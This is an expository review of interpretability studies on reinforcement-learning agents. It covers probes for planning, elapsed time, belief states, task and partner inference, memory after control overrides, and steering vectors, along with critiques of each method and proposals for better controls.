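A better control would give a second probe everything about the present that could help predict the future: the agent's true position and heading, its last few moves, its current view, its hunger and thirst, and the time elapsed. Researchers should compare this probe with one that also receives the hidden state, testing both on whole episodes held out from training. If adding the hidden state doesn't improve the predictions, decoding the agent's future from that state provides no evidence of a plan. For a fair comparison, researchers should allow both probes to be nonlinear, because the effect of a wall or a lake on the agent's route depends on where the agent is.

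Even if the hidden state improves a probe's predictions of where an agent will go, the improvement might come from memory instead of planning. A hidden state that records where the agent last saw food would help the probe, even if the agent chose each step only when it got there. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing moments when the agent is in the same place, with the same view and the same known food patches, but later goes to different patches.

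Simmons-Edler and colleagues don't report editing the hidden state, which would be necessary to test whether the agent uses what the probes decode. The simplest edit would shift the agent's encoded position, for example by 10 squares to the east while it heads for a patch it can't yet see. If the agent uses this code to reach a remembered location, it should end up about 10 squares too far west. Random edits of the same size should not produce this error. The shift has to be larger than the agent's field of view, or the agent would see the patch and correct its course.

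A test of planning would need to change where the agent goes later without changing its encoded current position. Researchers could pick moments when the agent is about to leave an empty patch for one of two known patches, both out of sight. They could then find the direction in the hidden state that distinguishes trips to one patch from trips to the other, remove any part of it that also changes the decoded current position, and add what remains to the hidden state once, before the agent sets off. If the edit only affects the next action, the agent should soon return to its original course. If it changes a stored destination, the agent should continue to the other patch, going around any obstacles.

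An agent can store a destination without having planned a sequence of actions to reach it. To show that it had such a plan, researchers would have to decode a point along the route and change only that point, much as Bush and colleagues altered squares on the Sokoban agent's planned route. If the agent then went to the same patch by way of the new point, and random edits had no such effect, that would be good evidence that it had planned the route before setting out.

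## Elapsed time, hidden facts and interruptions

Agents need some facts that they can't check by looking again. An agent can walk back to a lake to see it, but nothing on the screen shows how long ago a light flashed or which of two games the agent is playing. To act on such a fact, the agent needs a record of it, either inside the network or outside it.

### Timing an interval

Deverett and colleagues designed a timing task in which the agent controls where it looks on a screen. It starts each trial by looking at a central cross. A red cue flashes, and a yellow cue follows after an interval of 10 to 100 frames (0.17 to 1.67 seconds). The agent must then wait the same length of time before it looks at a target. It earns a reward if its wait is close enough to the interval.

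The recurrent agent was almost perfectly accurate, even at intervals that had not occurred in training, so it had learned a general rule and not just the ten durations it was trained on. To see how, the researchers computed the first principal component of the 128 numbers in its memory cell, the weighted sum that captures the most variation. This sum rose steadily after the red cue and fell after the yellow one, returning to its starting value when the interval had passed a second time.

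An agent can carry out this strategy by tracking a single number. If the interval is 60 frames, a counter that adds one per frame reaches 60 when the yellow cue appears. It then subtracts one per frame, and the agent looks at the target when the counter reaches zero.

The evidence for the counter is a correlation, because the researchers didn't edit the memory cell. The fall in the sum could also partly reflect where the recurrent agent was looking, since it moved its gaze steadily towards the target while it waited. The rise is more convincing, because the agent kept its gaze within a small area during that time. Resampling the memory cell could settle whether the agent relies on the counter. If researchers replaced the cell at the yellow cue with one from a 30-frame trial, an agent that relies on the counter should wait 30 frames, whatever interval it had just seen.

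### A clock outside the network

The feedforward agent, which has no memory cell, learned the task more slowly and less accurately. It waited too long after the shortest intervals and not long enough after the longest, as people and monkeys do. After the red cue, its gaze followed much the same path in every trial. When the yellow cue appeared, its gaze left this path for another that led to the target. The longer the interval, the further its gaze had moved along the first path, and the longer it then took to reach the target.

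This limits what a probe can reveal about memory. The position of the gaze affects what the agent sees, so a probe could decode the elapsed time from either agent, and its score would not show which one stored it. A recurrent agent could also learn to time its waits by moving its gaze, so having a hidden state does not prove that the agent uses it as a clock.

Researchers could distinguish the two strategies by shifting each agent's gaze, just before the yellow cue, back to an earlier point on its path. The feedforward agent should then act as though less time had passed and wait too briefly. An agent that counts internally should be much less affected.

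### Belief states

Agents often have to act on facts they can't be sure of. A belief state is the probability distribution over the unseen state of the world, given everything observed so far.

Suppose there is food behind either the left door or the right door, each equally likely. At every step the agent hears a noise, which comes from the food's side 80% of the time. If the first noise comes from the left, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the food is on the left:

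(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The next step starts from this value. A second noise from the left raises it to 0.64/0.68, or 0.94, and a noise from the right then lowers it back to 0.8.

If the food can move, the agent has to allow for that before it uses the next noise. Say the food changes sides with probability 0.1 at every step. A belief of 0.8 then becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and another noise from the left raises this to 0.92. The general rule combines both steps:

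new belief in s′ ∝ P(observation | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, action) × old belief in s

The sum runs over all previous states s, and the sign ∝ means that the results must be rescaled to add up to 1.

An agent that holds the correct belief state can act optimally without any other record of the past. When the food stays put, one noise from the left and the sequence left, left, right both give a belief of 0.8, so an optimal agent can treat the two histories alike. But to compute the belief exactly, an agent needs the probabilities in the formula, which a typical reinforcement learning agent does not receive. Researchers have therefore asked whether training on reward alone leads recurrent networks to compute something similar.

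### Beliefs that form during training

In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained five types of recurrent network to predict the discounted reward that would follow each action. They used tasks with known rules, so they could compute or approximate the correct belief and compare it with the networks' hidden states.

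In one task, the first observation, like the lamp in the corridor example, shows which way to turn at the end of a corridor of 50 or 100 identical squares. In another, the agent climbs a mountain and observes only a noisy measurement of its altitude.

Instead of a linear probe, the researchers used mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, whatever the form of the relationship. For a hidden state h and a belief b, it is

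I(h; b) = average of log₂ [p(h, b) / (p(h) p(b))]

It is 0 bits if the two are independent, and 1 bit if h settles one yes-or-no question about b that was evenly balanced. The probabilities in this formula are hard to compute for a network, so the researchers trained a second network T to tell real pairs of h and b from shuffled ones. Its scores give a lower bound on the mutual information:

I(h; b) ≥ average of T over real pairs − log(average of e^T over shuffled pairs)

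With natural logarithms, the result has to be divided by log 2 to convert it to bits.

Mutual information and the agents' reward both rose during training. In the 50-square corridor, the best networks reached about 6.5 bits, close to the maximum of 6.67, and no network with less than 5 bits earned the full reward. Across five versions of the tasks, the correlation between mutual information and reward ranged from 0.53 to 0.82.

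The total is a poor measure of whether a network remembers the treasure's location, the fact that matters most in the corridor. The maximum is log₂ 102, or 6.67 bits, because there are 51 positions and two possible treasure locations. Position accounts for 5.67 bits and the treasure's location for only 1, so a network could exceed 5 bits without any record of which way to turn. Position is useful to these networks because discounted reward depends on the distance to the treasure, but measuring the two separately would have been more informative.

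The correlation also has a weakness, because reward and mutual information would both tend to rise during training even if neither depended on the other. A second problem is that better agents visit different places, which changes the beliefs being measured. Lambrechts and colleagues addressed the second problem for one type of network by measuring mutual information while the agent acted at random, which kept the distribution of histories the same throughout training. Mutual information still rose.

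The best evidence that training selects useful information comes from an experiment that added one or four distractions to the observations. Each was a quantity that drifted at random, was observed with noise and had no effect on reward. During training, the hidden states generally gained information about the relevant part of the belief and lost information about the distractions. The exception was one type of network in the corridor, which kept the irrelevant information and, with four distractions, also failed to learn the task well.

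### Value without a belief

Predicting reward doesn't always require a full belief state. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks on simulated versions of experiments with mice, in which a reward follows an odour after 1.2 to 2.8 seconds. In one version, 10% of trials have no reward, so the correct belief about whether a reward is coming depends on how much time has passed. If no reward has arrived by the time half of all rewards would have, the probability that none is coming has risen from 10% to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.45), or about 18%.

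A linear regression on the activations of trained 50-unit networks accounted for 67% of the variation in the beliefs in this version, compared with 41% for untrained networks. Much of what the regression recovered therefore didn't depend on training.

Networks with only two units predicted reward well, but their activations contained a much poorer version of the beliefs. An agent that estimates value accurately may therefore be using a shortcut specific to its task.

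Trained and untrained networks differed most clearly in how their activations changed over time. Hennig and colleagues measured how long a network's activity took to settle after an odour and after a reward. The belief state takes longer to settle after an odour, because a reward may still be coming. Every trained network showed the same pattern, unlike the untrained ones.

### Log-odds and linear probes

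The form in which a network stores a belief affects how well a linear probe can read it. In the example with the two doors, the agent's belief p that the food is on the left can be written as log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). When the food stays put, Bayes' rule updates the log-odds by addition. Each noise from the left adds log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and each noise from the right subtracts the same amount. Starting from a belief of 0.5, which has log-odds of 0, two noises from the left give 2.77, which corresponds to the earlier probability of 0.94.

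Addition still works if the food moves predictably. If it changes sides at every step, the agent only has to reverse the sign of the log-odds before adding the next piece of evidence. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this. With many possible states, the belief has one logit for each, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. When each state always leads to the same next state, a linear recurrence can reproduce these logits exactly. In the simplest case, where no two states lead to the same next state, it has the form

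w_new = P·w_old + log-likelihoods of the new observation

Here w holds the logits, and the matrix P moves each logit to the next state. The log-likelihoods are the log probabilities of the observation in each state.

The rule no longer holds when changes are random. If the food changes sides with probability 0.1, log-odds of 1.39 shrink to 1.05 before the next noise (75% of their previous value), while log-odds of 2.77 shrink to 1.76 (63%). A fixed linear rule would shrink both by the same proportion. For changes that are only slightly random, Zhao and colleagues construct a different linear memory. They show that its errors in identifying the hidden state become rarer as the randomness decreases, at the same rate as those of the best possible method.

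If a hidden state contains the logits of a belief, a linear classifier can recover the belief exactly, because it computes weighted sums and then applies softmax. A linear regression trained to predict the probabilities will make errors even though the hidden state contains all the information, because probabilities level off as log-odds grow. Raising the log-odds from 0 to 1.39 raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, but raising them by about the same amount again, to 2.77, raises it only to 0.94.

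Hennig and colleagues' regression predicted probabilities, so their 67% may understate how much their networks stored. When they instead trained a linear classifier to identify the true state, its accuracy came close to that of the exact beliefs. We would expect this if the networks stored something like logits, but it doesn't prove that they did.

The theorem shows what a linear memory can store but doesn't establish what a trained one will store. Zhao and colleagues tested agents in a small game on a ring of 12 positions, where the agent sees only which of four beacons seems strongest. Agents that learned a linear memory from scratch earned less reward than one whose linear memory the researchers built from the game's rules.

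### A belief about which task this is

The hidden fact can also be the task itself. In meta-learning, an agent trains on many related tasks and keeps its hidden state from one episode to the next while the task stays the same. It can then explore in the first episode and use what it finds in later ones. Alver and Precup (2021) argue in *What is going on inside recurrent meta reinforcement learning agents?* that the hidden state carries a belief about which task the agent is facing.

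To test this, they trained a second agent whose hidden state they erased after every episode. From the second episode on, they told it which task it was in. If the ordinary agent carries forward only a belief about the task, the two agents should behave alike.

They did so in both environments tested. In one, the agent chooses between two levers ten times, and the same lever gives 1 point every time while the other gives nothing. Both agents guessed on the first try and chose correctly after that, averaging 9.5 points. In the other environment, the goal is at the left or right end of a corridor. Both agents searched for it in the first episode and went straight to it in the second.

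These results show that knowing the task is sufficient for this behaviour. They don't show what the hidden state contains, because Alver and Precup compared only behaviour and rewards. The tasks may not require a hidden state at all. The agent's input includes its previous action and reward, and if these carry over between episodes, a simple rule solves the lever task: repeat the last choice if it was rewarded, and switch if it wasn't. In the corridor, the agent could keep moving in the same direction and turn around only at an end with no goal. The agent's belief also never stays uncertain for long, since one reward in the lever task or one visit to the end of the corridor removes all doubt.

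Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, had already compared the memories of trained and optimal agents directly, in tasks where uncertainty lasts. Some tasks used two levers with unknown chances of paying out. An optimal agent needs to remember only the number of wins and losses for each lever. The researchers trained networks to translate the trained agent's memory into the optimal agent's memory and vice versa, then checked whether the translated memory led to the right outputs.

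Translation from the trained agent to the optimal one worked well, but the reverse was less reliable, probably because the trained agent's memory contains more than the belief it needs. For example, an optimal predictor of coin flips is in the same state after heads, tails, heads as after tails, heads, heads, because the counts are equal. A trained network may be in two different states because it also keeps the order.

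In the lever tasks, the memories of untrained agents could often be translated into the optimal memory about as well as those of trained agents. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large random network gives almost every history its own pattern of activations. A powerful enough translator can then recover the optimal memory from those patterns, and the one they used had three hidden layers. The trained agents' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from optimal, which is better evidence that they used the information.

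### After another controller takes over

All of these agents update their memory while choosing their own actions. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a safety system or a pilot temporarily takes control. Their agent steers a simulated drone across an area 20 metres wide with ten other aircraft in it. It detects at most three of them at a time, and it sees its destination for 5 steps and then not for the next 40. During an interruption, the agent's recurrent network continues to process observations.

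The task requires memory. An agent without memory reached the destination about 10% of the time with just three other aircraft, while the recurrent agent did so more than 75% of the time at every traffic level in training.

The researchers trained linear probes on the recurrent network's 64-number hidden state, using 250 simulated flights for training and 250 others for testing. They rescaled each target to have a standard deviation of 1 and scored the probes as

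D = 1 − RMSE²

where RMSE is the root-mean-square error. As with r² for the chess probes, a perfect score is 1. A score of 0.84 means a typical error of 0.4 standard deviations. In flights without interruptions, the scores were:

| What the probe predicts | D |
|---|---|
| Next action | 0.91 |
| Drone's current position | 0.80–0.86 |
| Distance to the nearest aircraft now | 0.72 |
| Position and nearest distance 10 steps earlier | 0.72–0.84 |
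| Position and nearest distance 30 steps earlier | 0.55–0.64 |
| Nearest distance 10 steps later | 0.70 |
| Nearest distance 30 steps later | 0.69 |

Conrad and colleagues interpret the scores for earlier steps as a fading memory. But the drone's observations include its distances from the edges of the area, and the drone covers only 1.5 metres in 10 steps, so a probe could estimate the earlier position quite well from the current one, as probes on foraging agents can. The scores for 30 steps back are harder to explain this way, though the drone is still within 4.5 metres of where it was.

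To measure the effect of interruptions, the researchers ran each flight twice from the same starting conditions, once with an interruption and once without. From 15 to 60 steps after the agent regained control, the probes generally recovered less information from the hidden state in the interrupted flights. The loss was largest and most consistent for the agent's next action and for past quantities. It was smaller for current quantities, probably because new observations replaced the missing information.

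### Lost or stored differently

A lower probe score after an interruption can mean that the information is gone, or that the network now stores it in a form the probe wasn't trained to decode. For example, a probe trained on normal flights might score 0.80 on normal flights and 0.50 on interrupted ones. If a new probe trained on interrupted flights scores 0.72 on them, then 0.22 of the 0.30 drop came from the change in form, and the remaining 0.08 is information that no linear probe of this kind could recover.

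Conrad and colleagues used two measures to make this distinction. For the first, they trained a separate probe for each condition, as in the example. For the second, they kept the original probe and subtracted an estimate of the error caused by the mismatch. The second measure still showed mostly positive gaps, so a changed code doesn't seem to explain the whole drop. However, interrupted flights also follow different paths, which may make the decoded quantities harder to predict.

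Larger gaps were associated with more cases in which the interrupted flight later failed when its uninterrupted twin succeeded. This happened in 39% of cases in the quarter of flights with the smallest gaps and 54% in the quarter with the largest. The relationship remained after the researchers accounted for how far the interruption had moved the drone, its heading and the distance to the nearest aircraft.

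They also tested the memory's effect directly by resampling, inserting the recurrent state from an interrupted flight into the uninterrupted twin at the moment when control would have returned. The drone's position and observation stayed the same, but collisions rose by 4.6%. This shows that the agent uses its memory. It is weaker evidence that the interruption damaged that memory, because the inserted state came from a drone in a different place and could mislead the agent even if it were perfectly accurate for the original flight. Inserting states from uninterrupted flights that had drifted equally far apart would show how much of the increase comes from this mismatch.

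Erasing the agent's memory when it regained control made collisions more frequent, so the interrupted state must still have contained something useful. The original agent could observe how the drone had turned, but not whether its own commands had caused the turn. Three new designs, which received information about when another controller had overridden the agent's commands, cut collisions after an interruption from 15% to between 4% and 6%. Their hidden states also remained easier to decode.

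Conrad and colleagues suggest using nonlinear probes to find out what information remains. But a nonlinear probe might recover information that the agent can't use, because researchers can train a new probe for a changed code, while the layers that turn the hidden state into an action stay fixed. A more practical test would be to train a small network to convert interrupted hidden states back into the usual code and let the agent continue from the result. If the agent then flew better, the information had survived in a form it couldn't use.

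## What agents represent about their partners

For an agent that works with others, what its partners will do is also hidden. It can often see where a partner is, but not where the partner is heading. Several researchers have trained probes to predict a partner's intention, meaning the goal or route it will follow, from an agent's activations. High probe scores are hard to interpret because a partner's movements reveal its destination, and because agents that train together can develop fixed, predictable habits.

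### Three agents and three landmarks

In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three agents to cover three landmarks on a flat surface. The reward was higher when every landmark had an agent close to it, and lower when agents collided. Nobody assigned landmarks to the agents, so each agent had to find one that the others would leave free. At every step, each agent received its own position and velocity, and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other agents. Its network had two hidden layers and no memory.

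The researchers recorded 4,000 episodes of 25 steps. For each step, they trained a linear classifier to predict, from one agent's activations, which landmark another agent would cover at the end of the episode. Guessing is right 33% of the time. Classifiers on the first hidden layer were right 50% to 70% of the time and beat chance from the first step. Classifiers on the raw observations or the second hidden layer did worse, and those on the agent's output did no better than chance. These results support the claim that the first hidden layer is a better source of the information than the observations, but not the stronger claim in the paper's introduction that a linear classifier can't decode it from the observations.

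Without memory, everything in the hidden layer comes from the current observation. The network has only put it in a form that a linear classifier can read, perhaps by computing distances. A partner at position a is closer to landmark l₁ than to landmark l₂ when

2a · (l₁ − l₂) > |l₁|² − |l₂|²

A linear classifier can't check this condition because doing so requires multiplying the partner's coordinates by the landmarks' coordinates, a product that a hidden layer can approximate. An agent that registers which landmark is nearest to each partner could therefore produce scores like these without representing what the partners are trying to do. Training the same classifier on the distances between partners and landmarks would show how much of the scores proximity explains.

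The partners may also have had no intention that could be represented. They had no private goals and no memory, so they chose each move from the current scene alone. The landmark a partner ends up covering depends on how the episode unfolds, and the partner need not have chosen it at the first step.

### Favourite landmarks

With the standard training method, the classifiers scored even higher, but only because each agent usually went to its own landmark. In one training run, agent 3 took landmark 3 in 99% of the episodes in which the group covered all three, so a classifier that always predicts landmark 3 for this agent is almost always right, regardless of the activations. Agents 1 and 2 took landmarks 1 and 2 about 75% of the time.

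Fixed favourites allow a group to succeed even if its members barely respond to one another. To test this, Matiisen and colleagues replaced two agents with scripted ones that always went to the same two landmarks, which left one landmark for the trained agent. In the same training run, the group covered all three landmarks this often:

| Landmark left free | With trained agent 1 | With trained agent 2 | With trained agent 3 |
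|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark 1 | 65% | 28% | 5% |
| Landmark 2 | 42% | 75% | 2% |
| Landmark 3 | 3% | 2% | 78% |

The group succeeded 73% of the time on average when the free landmark was the trained agent's favourite, and 14% of the time otherwise. An agent that inferred where its partners were going and acted on it should have gone to whichever landmark was free.

The researchers then trained new agents and shuffled their order in every episode, so that no agent could rely on a particular partner going to a particular place. The 50% to 70% scores come from these agents. The agents did about equally well with trained and scripted partners, which suggests that they respond to where the others go. But the researchers didn't edit any activations, so we don't know whether the agents' responses depend on the information decoded by the classifiers.

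### Three corridors and private goals

Private goals are a better test because the starting scene doesn't reveal where a partner will go. *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* (Calvin Cao, 2026) describes one such informal experiment, inspired by Bush and colleagues' Sokoban probes. Two agents start at the bottom of a 9×7 grid, and each must reach a goal at the end of one of three corridors. Each agent's input includes its own goal but not its partner's. If both enter a corridor at the same time, they collide and lose reward. The agents use a modified recurrent Sokoban network, so they can accumulate evidence about each other over several steps.

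Cao trained linear probes on one agent's memory cells to predict its partner's corridor. Macro F1 was 0.344 at the start of an episode, about the same as random guessing among three equally common answers, and rose to 0.903 by step five. The low starting score suggests that the agent picked up information about its partner's goal during the episode, and that this information was not leaking into its memory from the outset.

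The probe's score likely comes from the partner's visible movement. On such a small grid, the partner may already be in its corridor after five steps, and its position then reveals which corridor it chose. Cao reports no observation baseline, so the score could reflect only the partner's current position. A stricter test would use only moments when the partner is still outside the corridors, and compare cases where it stands on the same square but later enters different corridors. A probe that reads only the partner's position would fail this test, but one that reads a memory of the partner's earlier moves might still pass if those moves gave away the goal.

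### When both agents share a network

Cao points out another problem: both agents use the same weights, which affects how a successful probe should be interpreted. The shared weights don't pass one agent's goal directly to the other, because each agent has its own hidden state and its own goal.

An agent needs activations that distinguish the left, centre and right corridors to reach its own goal. Convolutional filters that respond to the agent in the right-hand corridor may respond similarly to its partner there. A probe could then decode the partner's corridor from features the network learned for the agent's own navigation, even if training produced no features specific to partners.

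An agent can infer what others want by reusing its own policy. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, mention earlier work by Raileanu and colleagues, whose agent infers another's goal by finding the goal that would best explain the other's actions if the other followed the agent's own policy. This works well when the two policies are identical, as in Cao's experiment, and may fail when they aren't. Pairing the agent with a separately trained partner that takes unusual routes would show whether the probe still works. If the probe fails until the partner enters a corridor, the agent was probably relying on the partner to behave as it would.

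### Why the edit did not change the route

To test whether the agent used the decoded information, Cao scaled the probe's weight vector for a corridor to the length of the memory cells' activations and added it to them during an episode. The agent's next action probabilities shifted slightly, but its route did not change.

Cao measured the shift by the KL divergence between the action probabilities with the edit (p) and without it (q):

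KL = Σ p(a) · log(p(a) / q(a))

The sum runs over all actions a. The result is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise, so almost any edit produces a positive value, whether or not it pushes behaviour in the predicted direction. Only the vector for the right-hand corridor had a larger effect than a random vector, 1.35 times as large. This is very weak evidence, because at least one of the three probe vectors would beat the random one 75% of the time if all four were equally likely to have the largest effect.

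Cao's preferred explanation is that the policy uses a different direction in activation space from the probe's. Suppose one activation is s + n and another is n, where s is 1 if the partner is going left and −1 if it is going right, and n is unrelated to s. A probe with weights (1, −1) subtracts the second activation from the first and recovers s perfectly. If the policy adds them instead, it gets s + 2n, so the partner's direction still affects what it does. But adding the probe's vector (1, −1) to the activations raises one by 1 and lowers the other by 1, which leaves their sum unchanged, so the edit doesn't affect the policy.

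Cao also suggests that the network spreads information about the partner's corridor over many weakly related directions, so an edit along one of them would leave most of the information intact. Both suggestions are plausible, but Cao didn't test either. Other agents, including the one in Craftax, have also had directions that a probe could read but that didn't steer the agent.

The agent may also not use the information. It can see its partner at every step, so it could avoid most collisions by reacting to the partner's current position, without predicting which corridor the partner will take. Even if it did predict the corridor, it would have little reason to change its route, because its goal determines where it must go. A false belief that the partner is about to enter the same corridor should mainly make it wait at the entrance. The route is therefore a poor measure of whether the edit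 worked, and counting how often the agent waits would be better.

How long the edit lasts also matters, because the next observation shows where the partner really is and could correct a false signal within a step or two. Bush and colleagues repeated their edits at every step until the Sokoban agent had passed the relevant square.

Resampling could narrow down these possibilities. Researchers could take two episodes that match in both agents' positions and the first agent's goal but differ in which corridor the partner is heading for, then swap the first agent's entire hidden state between them. This transfers all the stored information, whichever directions the network keeps it in. If the agent then waits for a partner that isn't coming, it uses the information about the partner's route, and the probe's vector was the wrong way to change that information. If the agent's behavior doesn't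 change even in episodes where a collision is likely, it probably doesn't use the information.

Cao then tested existing agents in the cooking game Overcooked. Their recurrent layer held only 64 numbers and no map of the kitchen. Adding a probe's vector for "dish" lowered the team's score by 20 points. The drop shows that the edit disturbed the agent, but without a comparison with random vectors, it is weak evidence of what the vector represents.

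### A partner's speed

Mon-Williams and colleagues avoided the problem of shared weights in their own version of Overcooked. They trained a recurrent agent to make soup with partners whose networks they had trained separately and then frozen. The partners differed in how quickly they could prepare ingredients and serve soup. An extra action let the agent choose which of these jobs its partner did, so it could get more reward by learning what each partner was good at.

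The agent assigned its partner's current job, so it didn't need to infer that job, but the partner's two speeds were hidden. Linear probes on the agent's hidden state predicted these speeds no better than chance at the start of an episode, and improved as the agent gained experience with the partner. The probes did much worse on an agent that had trained with the same variety of partners but couldn't assign their jobs. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that agents model their partners when they can influence what the partners do.

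The comparison supports a link between influence and what a probe can read, but some of the difference may come from the jobs the agent chooses to assign. An agent that keeps assigning a partner to serve soup has probably found that the partner serves quickly. If the hidden state records the assignment, a probe can use it to predict the partner's speed. An agent that can't assign jobs has no such record. Probes also worked fairly well on an agent that had trained with only one partner and so had never needed to tell partners apart. So some of the information must accumulate simply because a recurrent network processes what its partner does.

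Behaviour is better evidence that the agent adapts. When Mon-Williams and colleagues replaced the partner halfway through an episode with one that had the opposite strengths, soup production fell, then recovered as the agent reassigned the jobs. Even agents that couldn't see their partners delivered 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for one trained with a single partner and 1.08 for one without memory. These results show that some kind of memory helps, but the researchers did not edit the hidden state, and they suggest transplanting it from one episode to another as future work.

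### Units for waiting and going ahead

In *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) did intervene. They studied pairs of mice that had to poke their noses into separate ports at nearly the same time to get water, and trained pairs of artificial agents on a similar task. Each agent moves in its own half of an 8×8 grid, and both earn a reward if they reach their "nose-poke" squares within two steps of each other. Poking alone is penalized. The squares move after every successful trial, so the agents can't rely on a fixed rhythm. Each agent has its own 256-unit recurrent network, with no shared weights.

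The trained agents waited or moved back when their partner was far from its square. The researchers looked for units whose activity matched this behaviour. "Hold" units were most active when the agent was near its square and its partner was far away. "Proceed" units were most active when both were close. The researchers then set up to 40 units of one type to zero in each agent and compared the results with removing random units:

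| Units removed | Total pokes | Successful trials | Pokes without the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Little change | Fell | Rose |
| Proceed | Fell by 73% | Fell | No rise |
| Random | Little change | Little change | Little change |

Removing random units had little effect even when those units accounted for the same share of the network's total variation as the hold and proceed units.

The hold units provide more convincing evidence than the proceed units. Without the hold units, the agents poked about as often but at the wrong times, as we would expect if these units stop an agent from going ahead before its partner is ready. The proceed units might just drive the agent onto its square, in which case removing them would reduce poking even in a task where the partner didn't matter.

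Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), from the same laboratory, studied both agents' networks together in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*. They found that patterns of activity shared between two artificial agents emerged as the agents learned to interact. Disrupting the components behind these patterns substantially reduced the agents' social actions. However, two networks can have similar activity because both respond to the same events, so shared activity doesn't imply that either agent represents what the other intends.

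Jiang and colleagues' agents use information about their partners, but they observe all of it directly. Each agent's input includes its partner's position and the location of its partner's square, so the network can compute the partner's remaining distance at every step without inferring a goal. Researchers could test whether agents infer intentions by removing the partner's square from the input and giving the partner several possible squares to head for. The agent would then have to infer the partner's destination from its movements, and researchers could check whether the hold units respond to the partner's distance from that square before the partner arrives.

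## Gridworld agents, robot policies and learned simulators

In the experiment with two agents and three corridors, a probe predicted the partner's corridor well, but adding the probe's vector to the activations did not change the agent's route. Several studies from 2026 help explain how a direction that predicts a quantity well can still be poor for changing behaviour. They cover small gridworld policies, robot policies that learned by copying demonstrations, and networks that simulate video games.

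### Reading a height without controlling it

Suppose a robot's network stores the height of its gripper, in centimetres, in two activations. The first, h₁, is exact, and the second, h₂, contains small random errors. The next layer uses only h₂, and sets the arm's upward speed so that the gripper settles at 20 cm:

speed = 0.5 × (20 − h₂)

A linear probe for height will put all its weight on the exact activation, h₁, so its weights are (1, 0) and its predictions are perfect. Adding 4 × (1, 0) to the activations raises the probe's reading by 4 cm but leaves the speed unchanged, because the next layer gives h₁ zero weight. In general, if the next layer computes u · h, adding a vector v to h changes the result by u · v. Here u is (0, −0.5), which is at right angles to the probe's weights, so the change is zero.

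Adding a difference between average activations moves the gripper down. When the gripper is 4 cm higher, both activations are 4 higher, so the vector is (4, 4). Adding it lowers the speed by 2 cm per second, because the network responds as if the gripper were too high. To raise the gripper, an edit has to lower h₂, which is the direction of the gradient of the speed.

In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), the direction that best separated the cases on a set of conflicting instructions scored only 0.156 on the study's measure of steering success. Steering with it made the model refuse and repeat itself. The average of four probes' weights separated the cases less well but scored above 0.65 in six of eight conditions.

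### Two routes to one goal

Vectors from contrasting examples can also fail because the examples don't differ at the moment that matters. *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) shows this with a small feedforward policy trained to reach a goal, a standard reinforcement learning task. The policy could take an upper or a lower route to the goal, and it took the upper one 43% of the time. The aim was to make it prefer one route without changing its weights.

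The usual way to compute a steering vector is to subtract the average activations on one route from those on the other. But every run begins on the same square with the same observation, so a feedforward policy computes the same activations there whichever route it takes. The agent chooses its route only on that square, where the difference is therefore zero. Averaging over whole runs does give a nonzero vector, but it comes from the squares the agent reaches after choosing. The cheese vector in the maze network avoided this problem because it was computed from two different images. A recurrent agent might also avoid it if its hidden state already differed before the choice.

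Poupart and colleagues instead compute

v = average of (G − b) × ∇_h log π(a | o)

Here G is the total reward from a run under a new, temporary objective, such as +1 for reaching the goal by the upper route and −1 for the lower. The baseline b can be the average of G. The gradient ∇_h log π(a | o) is the direction to change the activations h to make the chosen action, a, more probable given the observation o. Reinforcement learning algorithms such as REINFORCE use the same formula to adjust a network's weights.

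A simplified example uses one run along each route and only the actions "up" and "down" at the starting square. The output layer computes the logits for these actions with weights u_up and u_down. If the probability of "up" is 0.43, the upper run contributes 0.57(u_up − u_down). The lower run's gradient is 0.43(u_down − u_up), which its reward of −1 turns into 0.43(u_up − u_down). Both runs therefore push along u_up − u_down, the direction that most directly affects the choice between the two actions.

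The results, with each method fitted to runs of the original policy, were:

| Method | Upper route when steering up | Lower route when steering down |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 43% | 57% |
| Random vector | 45% | 57% |
| Difference of averages | 41% | 52% |
| Policy gradient vector | 82% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning the weights | 86% | 92% |

Two more elaborate methods based on the same contrast did little better than the difference of averages. The policy gradient vector worked equally well when the researchers fitted it to a single run per route. They applied it at two layers and the contrast methods at only one, but the extra layer doesn't explain the gap, because the gradient vector still reached 81% when restricted to the layer the contrast methods used.

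The probabilities on individual squares give a better idea of what the vector does. After steering, the probability of moving up from the start rose from 0.42 to 0.73. But in the top-right square, where the agent has to move down to reach the goal, the probability of moving down fell from 0.93 to 0.75, and the probability of moving up, which is useless there, rose from 0.05 to 0.19. The vector therefore seems to favour the action "up" as well as the upper route. Poupart and colleagues acknowledge that a change in behaviour doesn't by itself establish what a vector means.

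They also tested the method on Maia, a chess network trained by imitation to predict human moves. They fitted separate vectors for forks, pins and skewers, using 40 puzzles for each. A single vector multiplied the typical probability of the correct move by about 1.5, and all three together multiplied it by about 2.2. Fine-tuning had similar effects but required storing nearly 600 times as many numbers. Every type of puzzle gained more from the three vectors together than from its own vector alone, perhaps because the vectors share a general preference for tactical moves. Testing the fork vector alone on pin puzzles would check this.

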